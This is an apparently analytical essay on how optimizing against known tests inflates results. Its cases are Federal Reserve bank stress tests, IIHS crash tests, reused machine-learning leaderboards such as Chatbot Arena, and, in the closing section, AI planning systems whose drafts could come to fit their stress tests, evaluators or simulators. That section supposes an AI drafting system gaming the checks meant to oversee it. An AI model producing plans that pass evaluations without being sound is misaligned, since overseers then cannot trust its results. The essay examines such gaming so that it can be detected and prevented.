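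Publication could also improve the models. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large banks, cites research suggesting that different modeling assumptions can produce significantly different results. Outside experts can't easily check the assumptions of a confidential model. Stephen Miran, another governor, expected public comments to improve the rules over time (*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, 2025). Frame and colleagues could measure the errors in the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test partly because OFHEO had published its parameters, but publication did not lead OFHEO to correct those errors while the test was in force.

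Barr (2025) raised ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He expects banks to buy risky assets whose losses the models underestimate, make their balance sheets look safer when tested, and use more temporary hedges. He also expects them to hold less capital above the required level, because a predictable requirement makes a safety margin seem less necessary. According to Barr, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

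He also warned that public comments could make the models steadily more lenient. Suppose a model has 100 estimates that are equally likely to be too harsh or too lenient. Banks have an incentive to point out only the ones that are too harsh. If the Federal Reserve corrects all of these, each correction makes the model more accurate, but the remaining errors all make banks look safer than they are. Comments from people with no stake in lower requirements could offset this, if enough of them have the time and expertise to study the models.

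Barr said that, even before anyone commented on the proposal, the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected a new model of bank income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on industry estimates that banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. This dispute is about how strict the models should be, and it would exist even if the models had stayed secret.

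Barr's alternative is to stop using the test to set capital requirements. A fixed rule would set the buffer instead, probably with an extra capital requirement for trading risk at the biggest banks. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models confidential, change them quickly and run several scenarios without affecting any bank's requirement. Banks would have less reason to game the test, but a fixed rule is also known in advance, so they could look for assets that it treats too leniently. Barr acknowledges that requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely.

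The Federal Reserve could also publish the models but withhold the scenario until after the date of the balance sheets it tests. The scenario would then work more like a test ensemble. Banks could check the equations for mistakes but would have trouble buying a hedge that fit the scenario exactly. They could still exploit a model that underestimated losses on some type of loan in every plausible recession.

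### Many banks using one model

The financial system faces an additional risk if all banks optimize against the same model. Suppose there are 20 types of loan that would each actually lose 5 percent in a severe recession, and that the published model's estimates of these losses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 3.1 percent. A bank that moves all its lending into that type cuts its projected loss by more than a third without becoming any safer.

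If 32 banks run this search with the published model, they all choose the same type of loan. If each bank uses its own model, and the models' errors are independent, the banks spread out, with fewer than two per type on average. If one type then loses 8 percent instead of 5, the loss would probably hurt only a few of the banks with separate models, whereas it would hurt all or none of the banks using the published model, depending on which type they had chosen.

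Real banks would not converge this completely, because they have different customers and expertise. Barr worries that they will invest less in their own models and concentrate on assets that do well under the Federal Reserve's models, leading to what he calls a "model monoculture". Confidential models could have a similar but weaker effect, since banks can learn from published results which assets do well.

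The test would not penalize this convergence. As Barr points out, it does not include contagion, the extra losses if several large banks got into trouble at once. If many banks had to sell the same loans, for example, prices would fall further and each bank would lose more. A bank's score depends on its own balance sheet, not on how many other banks hold the same assets. Each bank could therefore improve its result while the system became more fragile.

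### The 2026 test and the final rules

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios for that year's test that were very similar to the published drafts. Unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fell by 39 percent. The fall in house prices was much larger than in OFHEO's scenario or the real crash. The unemployment peak was the minimum in the existing policy, so a bank could have guessed it without seeing the draft.

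The Federal Reserve ran its 2026 stress test with mostly the same models as in 2025. It also decided to leave the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took public comments into account. Barr opposed both decisions (Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). He wanted the buffers to reflect the banks' current risks and said that several adjustments to the models had made the test less severe.

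The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that all 32 banks in its stress test stayed above their minimum capital requirements. Their projected loan losses exceeded $708 billion, but their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Compared with the previous year, higher loan losses and smaller gains on securities lowered projected capital, but higher interest income more than made up for this.

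These results are weak evidence of whether banks will game published scenarios. The test could not change banks' capital requirements, so they had less to gain from adjusting their balance sheets than in a normal year. A bank could still have wanted a good result to reassure investors.

The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, again by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). TNOnline, a Brazilian news site, reports in *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* that the Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any major model changes. The rules also set out the models for the 2027 test. Barr voted against the rules, saying that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

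The rules also change the test for banks with large trading operations. These banks previously faced one global market shock, a sudden large change in market prices. They will now face two each year, and the larger loss will count. A hedge that pays out in only one shock will therefore help less, because the other can still determine the result. If banks know both shocks in advance, they can look for hedges that cover both, so the change makes gaming the test more expensive but does not prevent it.

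From 2028, the Federal Reserve will calculate each bank's buffer from the average of its last two test results. It expects the rules together to reduce year-to-year changes in requirements by about 50 percent without much effect on the total. Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. Each year, the average changes by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If results vary independently around a constant level, these changes are typically half as large as changes in the yearly results.

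Averaging also delays the response to new risks. If a bank takes on more risk and its projected loss rises by 2 points, its requirement rises by 1 point after the first test and by another point after the second. A bank that makes its balance sheet look safer for a single test gets half the reduction for two years instead of the full reduction for one. The total benefit is about the same, so averaging makes requirements steadier but doesn't remove the incentive to game the test.

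## Car designs and known crash tests

Carmakers know in advance which crash tests their cars will face. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by auto insurers, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)* (2012) specifies an impact at 64.4 ± 1 kilometers per hour (40 mph), with 25 ± 1 percent of the car's width hitting the barrier. Engineers can run the same test on their own designs as often as their budget allows.

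In crash testing, the car's design is the plan and each test impact is a scenario. Real crashes differ in speed, angle, point of impact, the weight of the other vehicle and who is sitting where. The main danger is that a handful of fixed impacts is too narrow a set to represent them all. Simulator error is a smaller problem than in a computer model because the tests use real cars, although a barrier and a dummy still stand in for another vehicle and a person.

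Carmakers have a commercial reason to design for these impacts. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, surveyed US dealers after the Volvo S60 did well in a new test. They sold 41 percent more S60s in the week after the results were announced than in the week before. That earlier week was slow, though, and the rise over the week preceding it was only about 16 percent.

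### An impact that misses the main beams

In IIHS's original frontal test, introduced in 1995, 40 percent of the car's width hits a deformable barrier. By 2012 nearly all new vehicles earned good ratings in it, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. In about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated vehicles, only the front corner took the impact, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). IIHS therefore added the small-overlap test, in which 25 percent of the width hits a rigid barrier.

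The first group was 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Claims Journal (2012) lists two good ratings, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. Frame rails, the long beams in the front of a car, absorb energy as they crumple. In a small-overlap crash the barrier often misses them, so the force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet. The occupant compartment then has to withstand most of the energy.

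Adrian Lund, then president of IIHS, said that most automakers designed their vehicles "to ace" the existing frontal tests. Automotive Fleet, which quotes him, also reports that Volvo had run similar small-overlap tests since the late 1980s, so the scenarios it designed for already included one like IIHS's new one. The Volvo S60 had the strongest structure in the group, with reinforced upper rails and a steel cross member below the instrument panel.

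The low ratings don't prove that the other carmakers had overfitted their designs to the old test. The new impact was also harder to withstand, because the car had less structure to absorb it, and a car designed without any test in mind might have done just as badly. A fairer comparison would keep the speed, barrier and overlap the same and change only something designers had been able to ignore.

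### The untested side

IIHS made that comparison in 2016 by running the small-overlap test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings they would have earned:

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Comparison of the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar performance |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure; head slid between airbags |
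| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Similar performance |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same, but the passenger side gave way much more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same, but the passenger side gave way much more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different; 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different; 13 inches more intrusion |

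Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. In the passenger-side tests, the Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off and the RAV4's door opened. The Forester and the CX-5 probably had stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver side only, a difference an inspector can't see from outside.

Some decline was likely even if carmakers hadn't designed to the test. IIHS chose these SUVs because they had scored well, and two crashes of the same model never give exactly the same result. Cars are also asymmetrical because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side. IIHS thought that normal variation could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but it can't plausibly explain a 13-inch difference.

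A further check makes designing to the test the most likely explanation. IIHS also ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Carmakers sell many of these models in right-hand-drive countries, where testers hit the other side, so a global design has to pass the moderate-overlap test on both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it hit only the left side. The RAV4 was strong on both sides in the moderate-overlap test, but its right side was weak in a small-overlap crash.

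Strengthening only the driver's side may have been reasonable. Every car on the road has a driver, but many have no front passenger, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. IIHS did not crash earlier versions of the same SUVs, so the study does not show that passengers were worse off than before, and their protection may not have changed. But a buyer who assumed the good rating also applied to the passenger side would have been wrong about most of these models.

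Ford made a similar choice between body styles. For the 2015 F-150 pickup, it added parts to the front frame of the crew cab, the version with four full doors. The crew cab then earned a good small-overlap rating. Ford didn't add the parts to the extended cab, whose steering column moved eight inches toward the dummy in the same test. Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had started with the crew cab because it made up 83 percent of retail sales. Ford added reinforcements to the extended cab for the next model year, according to Consumer Reports.

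### How ratings changed after new tests

When IIHS published the 2016 results, it said it might start rating the passenger side. It began in October 2017, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars got good ratings. None had a marginal or poor structure. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side* (IIHS, 2017) suggests that some manufacturers had responded to the announcement, since many of the cars had improved passenger airbags. Small SUVs, a separate group, also improved, with five of seven earning good ratings in a round that FenderBender (2018) reported the following April.

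Driver-side ratings took longer to rise. At the start, about 10 percent of vehicles were rated good and 40 percent poor. Two-thirds of 2017 models were rated good, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides. Carmakers had by then learned how to handle this type of crash, so they could improve the passenger side partly by applying a known solution.

The same thing has happened after later changes to the tests. Cars that had nearly all earned the top rating in the old version did much worse in the revised one.

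| Revised test | Good ratings in the old test | First results in the revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Side impact, heavier and faster barrier (2021) | 20 of 20 small SUVs | 1 good, 9 acceptable, 8 marginal, 2 poor |
| Moderate overlap, with a back-seat dummy (2022) | 15 of 15 small SUVs | 2 good, 1 acceptable, 3 marginal, 9 poor |
| Whiplash, two impact speeds (2026) | Nearly all vehicles | 4 good, 9 acceptable, 2 marginal, 3 poor |

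The drop in the side test is only partly evidence of overfitting. The new barrier weighs 4,200 pounds instead of 3,300 and travels at 37 mph instead of 31, which gives it 82 percent more energy, so any car would do worse. But the new barrier also tends to bend around the pillar between the front and rear doors, as real SUVs and pickups do, and dent the doors on either side. A strong pillar alone no longer protects the people inside, which does point to designs fitted narrowly to the old test. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) says carmakers will probably have to strengthen the door beams as well.

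The back-seat result arose instead because the old moderate-overlap score did not count injuries in the back. IIHS kept the test's speed, overlap and barrier and added a dummy behind the driver. Carmakers had fitted the front seats with belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then release some webbing to spare the chest, but had often left them out of the back. Among people wearing seat belts in 2007 and newer models, those in the back are 46 percent more likely to be fatally injured than those in front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). The back seat used to be safer than the front. Much of the reversal comes from better protection in front, so it doesn't mean that the back seat became more dangerous.

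By March 2026, IIHS required a good rating in this revised test for both of its safety awards. IIHS (2026) counted 63 winners under the tougher rules, compared with 48 at the same point a year earlier. No minivan or small pickup won, and many of them still failed to protect back-seat passengers well enough. The Miami Herald reported on another batch of 16 vehicles, of which seven were rated marginal in the revised test and two were rated poor.

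Ratings for automatic braking have risen faster. IIHS's revised test uses speeds of 31, 37 and 43 mph and three targets: a car, a motorcycle and a truck trailer. In April 2024, three of the first ten small SUVs tested were rated acceptable or good (IIHS, 2024). More than 70 percent of the 85 vehicles tested from model year 2025 reached that level, as did more than 77 percent of the 2026 models tested by March. These groups contain different kinds of vehicles, so the figures measure the trend only roughly.

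According to an IIHS (2025) overview of its tests, automatic braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by about half, but nobody has yet shown that a good rating in this braking test means fewer crashes. In AAA tests of four 2026 models, summarized by Automotive Fleet, the brakes prevented collisions in standardized intersection scenarios, but three of the cars crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. Four cars are too few to show how common such gaps in performance are, and the turning-vehicle scenario may simply be harder.

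### Deaths in real crashes

Good crash-test ratings go with fewer deaths in real crashes, which suggests that carmakers have done more than learn to pass the tests. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) compared drivers in real frontal crashes, adjusting for driver age and sex and for vehicle type and weight. Drivers of vehicles with a good small-overlap rating were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The risk was 11 percent lower for an acceptable rating and 5 percent lower for a marginal one, though the marginal result was not statistically significant. A good rating therefore added little benefit over an acceptable one.

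The 12 percent covers all frontal crashes, because federal databases don't identify those with a small overlap. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths in poor-rated vehicles, and the new designs helped only in those crashes, the risk of death in them must have fallen by nearly half. The designs might instead have helped a little in every frontal crash. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but either way the benefit extended to real crashes whose speeds and angles differed from the test.

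The evidence for side impacts is stronger. Drivers of vehicles rated good in the original side test were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. But that test used a fixed, published impact, and many of the SUVs with good ratings did badly when IIHS changed the barrier. The cars were safer than their predecessors, but less protective than their perfect record in the old test implied.

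Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated the total effect of five tests. For each year they calculated

lives saved = deaths × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G).

Here E is how much lower the death rate is in good-rated vehicles than in all the others, G is the share of rated vehicles on the road that are good, and G₀ is that share when the test began. With 1,000 deaths, an E of 20 percent, a G₀ of 10 percent and a G of 90 percent, the formula gives about 195 lives saved. Applying it separately to people with and without seat belts and adding up the results for 1999 to 2024 gives an estimate of 48,352 lives saved.

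| Test | E, belted | E, unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 19% | 44% |
| Small overlap, driver side | 20% | 25% |
| Small overlap, passenger side | 3% | 16% |
| Side impact | 47% | 58% |
| Roof strength | 19% | 36% |

The total is probably less certain than its five digits suggest. Schumacher and colleagues work for the organization whose program they evaluated, and they did not adjust for drivers' age and sex or for vehicle weight. They also divided deaths by registered vehicles, so a model whose owners rarely crash looks protective even if it isn't. Driver behavior helps explain why sports cars have higher death rates than ordinary cars, according to IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines*. The small-overlap estimates of 20 and 25 percent are well above Teoh and Monfort's adjusted 12 percent, even though Teoh and Monfort compared against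 only poor-rated vehicles, which should show a larger difference. Still, other adjusted studies also found lower death rates in better-rated vehicles, so differences between buyers probably don't explain the whole benefit.

The passenger-side figure is the weakest, with an E of 3 percent for belted occupants and 185 lives saved in total. The repairs on that side may have helped little outside the test, or the figure may be low because the study counted deaths among all front-row occupants, apparently including drivers, whom a stronger passenger side would hardly help. The study also covers only a few years of the test, and no separate study of that rating exists.

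### Finding the next test

Each new test makes designers prepare for an impact they could previously ignore. This improves the cars, but once nearly all of them pass, the test is little help in telling which is safer. IIHS has dealt with this by using real crashes as its test ensemble, looking for injuries that still happen in good-rated cars and building the next test around them. The method is slow because people have to be hurt before the gap appears in the records. IIHS introduced the small-overlap test 17 years after its first frontal test.

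Testers can find gaps sooner by running crashes that don't yet count toward a rating, as they did with the seven passenger-side crashes. They could also crash current models at 20 and 30 percent overlap, or at slightly different speeds. If the results changed gradually, the reinforcements would probably work across a range of real crashes. A sharp drop in performance just outside the published limits would mean that designers had fitted the reinforcements too closely to the test. Such trials are expensive because each one destroys a car, and ratings based on varying impacts would be harder to compare between models.

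IIHS used insurance claims data to revise its whiplash test in January 2026. The old test put a car's seat on a sled and simulated a rear impact at 20 mph. Neck injury rates were 15 percent lower in vehicles with good ratings than in those with poor ones, so designing to the test had helped. By 2022 virtually every vehicle passed, yet insurance claims still differed between models. IIHS (2026) tested the seats of 36 recent vehicles at three speeds to find measurements associated with higher claim rates. The new test uses impacts at 20 and 30 mph and adds several of these measurements, such as how far the pelvis moves.

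IIHS chose those measurements by searching a fairly small sample, so some may fit these 36 seats better than they will fit others. Insurance claims for seats designed after 2026 will provide new data for testing both the measurements and the designs. If claim rates fall as ratings rise, the new seats are protecting people's necks, but if only the ratings rise, carmakers have probably found ways to improve the measurements without preventing the injuries.

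## Test sets reused by many competitors

Unlike carmakers, who know exactly which impact a published crash test uses, competitors in machine learning usually can't see the answers in the test set. These answers are a holdout, data reserved for judging entries, like a test ensemble. But competitors can submit an entry, see its score, and use that score to revise the entry and submit again. Each score they use this way reveals a little about the holdout, so after many rounds an entry may fit that particular holdout and do worse on new data, which researchers call adaptive overfitting.

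### A high score from random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much a competitor can overfit to a reused test set. Suppose a competition has 12,000 yes-or-no questions, and the organizer calculates public scores from 4,000 of them without revealing which. A competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The scores average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The competitor keeps the 500 or so sets that scored above 50 percent and combines them by majority vote on each question.

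The kept sets are right on about 50.6 percent of the 4,000 public questions. On each question, about 253 of the 500 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 11, so the majority is right about 61 percent of the time. On the other 8,000 questions, the combined entry still gets 50 percent, because the scores contained no information about them.

| Random sets submitted | Best single set, public score | Majority vote, public score | Majority vote, fresh questions |
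|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

Picking the luckiest set of answers is the ordinary optimizer's curse. With k submissions and n public questions, it inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(ln k / n). Combining the sets uses information from all the scores, so the inflation grows much faster, with √(k/n). The competitor needs to know only whether each score was above or below 50 percent, so rounding the scores does little to prevent this unless the rounding is very coarse.

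Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions, uses a second set of hidden answers for the final ranking. That ranking exposes the false gain, but the public scores can still mislead competitors until then.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets analysts use a holdout many times. An analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares the model's average result on the training data with that on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets a figure with random noise added.

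This prevents competitors from gaining by random guessing. Nearly every random set of guesses scores close to 50 percent on both the training data and the holdout, so the competitor gets the same answer each time and can't tell which sets to keep. When the two results differ, the noise protects the holdout. Dwork and colleagues chose the noise so that changing any one data point would barely change the probability of each answer, a property called differential privacy. An analyst can then learn very little about individual points.

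This protection makes the answers less precise. The algorithm can also handle only a limited number of models that overfit. The number of good models it can confirm grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitted models it can handle grows only with the square of that size. The guarantee assumes that the data are independent and that the results lie within a fixed range. A planner measuring flood damage, which has no obvious upper limit, would have to cap the values first.

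### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If a competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers one after another, only seven or eight are likely to set a new record, even with no margin. The competitor then has only those few useful sets to combine, instead of 500.

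Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best reported score is at most proportional to

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3).

With 4,000 public questions, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this limit by about 13 percent, while √(k/n) becomes 32 times as large. The right margin is hard to guess, so they also give a version that requires an improvement of about one standard error over the previous best. They acknowledge that this test is a rule of thumb, because the submissions depend on earlier scores.

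Under the Ladder, competitors can't tell a near miss from a terrible entry, and they don't see small real improvements, which may add up. The Ladder's protection also weakens if one person opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality to see how much the lost feedback would affect a real ranking. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. The replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but it gives little evidence of how much the Ladder helps, because that competition had little overfitting to begin with. It also couldn't show how competitors would have behaved with less feedback.

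### New test images for old benchmarks

Four years later, two studies found much less damage from reuse than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled pictures that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. They drew pictures from the original sources and followed the same selection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet one.

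| Model | Original test | New test | Original and new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 and 1 |
| Random features, an older method, on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 and 31 |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 and 3 |
| AlexNet, an early neural network, on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 and 64 |

Later models had smaller drops, which suggests that something other than overfitting caused the drops. These models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test, so adaptive overfitting should have made their drops larger. Each additional point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the rankings hardly changed.

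Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. They asked paid workers which pictures matched each label, and built three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the pictures workers chose least often and 2.1 points higher on the version with the pictures they chose most often. Small differences in selection can therefore produce drops as large as the one they found. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

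### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle data avoid most of this uncertainty, because the organizers usually split one test set at random into a public and a private part. A systematic gap between the scores on the two parts is therefore more likely to come from overfitting than from harder questions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared these scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

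Public and private scores agreed closely in most of the competitions, including one with more than 35,000 submissions. Even among the top tenth of entries, the gap between the two scores was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. More sensitive statistical tests found gaps larger than chance would produce, most often among the top entries, so some overfitting probably occurred.

Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had clearly higher public scores. One had not split its data at random. The others had very little independent data, such as a public test of 90 examples or a test of about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. Recordings from the same person are not independent of one another, and neither are overlapping windows cut from one river record.

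*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches over the settings that control how a model learns. About 40 percent of the searches showed at least some overtuning, a form of overfitting in which the search settles on a worse model because it looks better on the validation data.

### Why reuse did so little damage

Most competitors are trying to build a good model, and they don't use the feedback the way the random guesser does. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. If they pay attention to a score only when it clearly beats the previous best, they ignore most of the information that could lead to overfitting.

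Competitors also submit similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the pictures, compared with the 62 percent expected if they made mistakes independently. Only the other 15 percent of pictures can separate two such models' scores, so chance affects the difference less. On a test of 50,000 pictures, the difference has a standard deviation from chance of about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.28 for independent models.

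Mania and colleagues calculate that, without counting this similarity, researchers could test about 257,000 models on those 50,000 pictures and be 95 percent confident that every score was within 1 point of its true value. Counting the similarity raises that number about fourfold. Both figures assume that researchers choose all the models before seeing any scores, so they don't directly cover adaptive tuning.

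The number of possible answers may matter too. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no question, but rules out only one option when there are 1,000 possible labels.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 50 points above another is expected to win about 57 percent of the votes between them.

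Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the site between January and March 2025. Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had 16 more on the site's vision leaderboard. The study also simulated how much a developer could gain by choosing the best of several variants, but its figures are inconsistent. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary box reports about 100 points from 10.

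Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is unremarkable, since each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. With errors that large, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be rated about 22 points too high.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the larger gains. The operators say the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, and estimate an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is plausible, because the rating error at 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of around 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models would gain about 14 points by chance. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the variants, and much of it would then come from finding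 a better model, which is a legitimate use of a test.

The operators also argue that the inflation disappears as new users vote on the published model. This is true of inflation caused by luck in the early votes, as long as the rating gives the new votes enough weight. The operators promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, they would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say only a few companies knew they could test many variants, while LMArena says its policy was public and open to everyone. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

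New votes from Arena users can't show whether a model that suits them does worse elsewhere. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by real users.

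### Public and hidden questions in 2026

A published test can also lose value if its questions end up in the training data of later models. Many developers of benchmarks therefore publish some questions and hide the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring

inflation gap = score on public tasks − score on matched hidden tasks,

but cautions that part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty that the matching missed.

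Results from 2026 vary. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found a correlation of about 0.97 between public and hidden results across 47 model configurations, and no sign of inflated public scores. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 hidden tasks. Most models scored higher on the public tasks. The gaps ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points, averaging 8.4 for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. A uniform difference in difficulty would not explain why the gaps vary by company, but the two halves may contain different kinds of tasks that suit some companies' models better. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason to investigate and does not claim that any model memorized the tasks.

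In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models averaged 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 hidden ones. With only 30 public questions, a few hard ones could produce this difference and also hide some inflation in the public scores.

*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes adaptive overfitting in one entry to a muscle ultrasound competition. Large design choices made using the public leaderboard also helped on the private data, but small ones did not. A public gain of 0.003, with a standard error of 0.005 to 0.008, had only a 60 to 70 percent chance of reflecting a real improvement. The competitors had kept many such corrections because they raised the public score.

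### Repeated tests on one scenario ensemble

The earlier bound based on counting plans requires the planner to fix the list of candidates before drawing the scenarios. A planner who revises a plan after each test has no fixed list, but the test results still limit how many plans the search could reach. After k yes-or-no results, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of results, and Dwork and colleagues use this kind of count to prove guarantees for adaptive searches.

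Suppose a planner tests 1,000 plans on one ensemble and wants to be 99 percent confident that no plan's pass rate there is more than 5 percentage points too high. The following numbers of scenarios are enough:

| What the planner learns between tests | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because all 1,000 plans were fixed in advance | 2,300 |
| Yes or no, and the planner stops after the tenth "no" | about 13,000 |
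| Yes or no after every test | about 140,000 |
| The exact pass rate after every test | about 3 million |

The last three figures are for the worst possible search, and ordinary searches probably need far fewer questions. The random guesser with 1,000 submissions could gain no more than about 5 points on a test of 20,000 questions. Still, the table shows why planners should limit both the number of rounds and the detail of the feedback. A list of failed scenarios reveals even more than an exact pass rate, because the planner can fix the plan for each failure.

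The cap on stored water in the California reservoir study was a repair of this kind. It took only one extra round and had a physical justification, so it probably caused little overfitting. After fifty such repairs, a perfect record on the same ten years would be much weaker evidence that the plan works in other years.

Repeated testing is safer when the candidates are similar. If all the release rules have the same form, with three adjustable numbers, most of them will pass and fail in the same years. The planner can't combine lucky rules as freely as the random guesser combined answers, because changing a number to improve releases during one flood also changes the releases in other years. A rule with many branches can treat each flood separately, which makes it more like the random guesser's majority vote.

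Planners who have a scenario generator can avoid most of the problem by drawing a new test ensemble for each round, if they can run the extra simulations. Those who depend on a historical record can't replace it, so they could use part of it for repeated pass-or-fail checks and keep the rest for a single test of the final plan.

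## AI systems that optimize against a known test

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to help plan important tasks without giving any one system control over the outcome. Eric Drexler, writing at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes "open agencies" instead of opaque, unitary agents. In an open agency, one AI system drafts plans, others stress-test them, and people decide which plan to carry out. davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* outlines a related approach. He added in 2024 that his later research programme, Safeguarded AI, had made the draft largely out of date, though he still considers the programme an open agency architecture.

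Dividing the work this way gives people a chance to catch a bad plan before anyone acts on it. But the stress tests can become a search ensemble if the drafting system sees the scores or someone keeps only the drafts that score well. The approved plan may then score well because it fits the particular scenarios, simulator or evaluators.

### Three routes to a false pass

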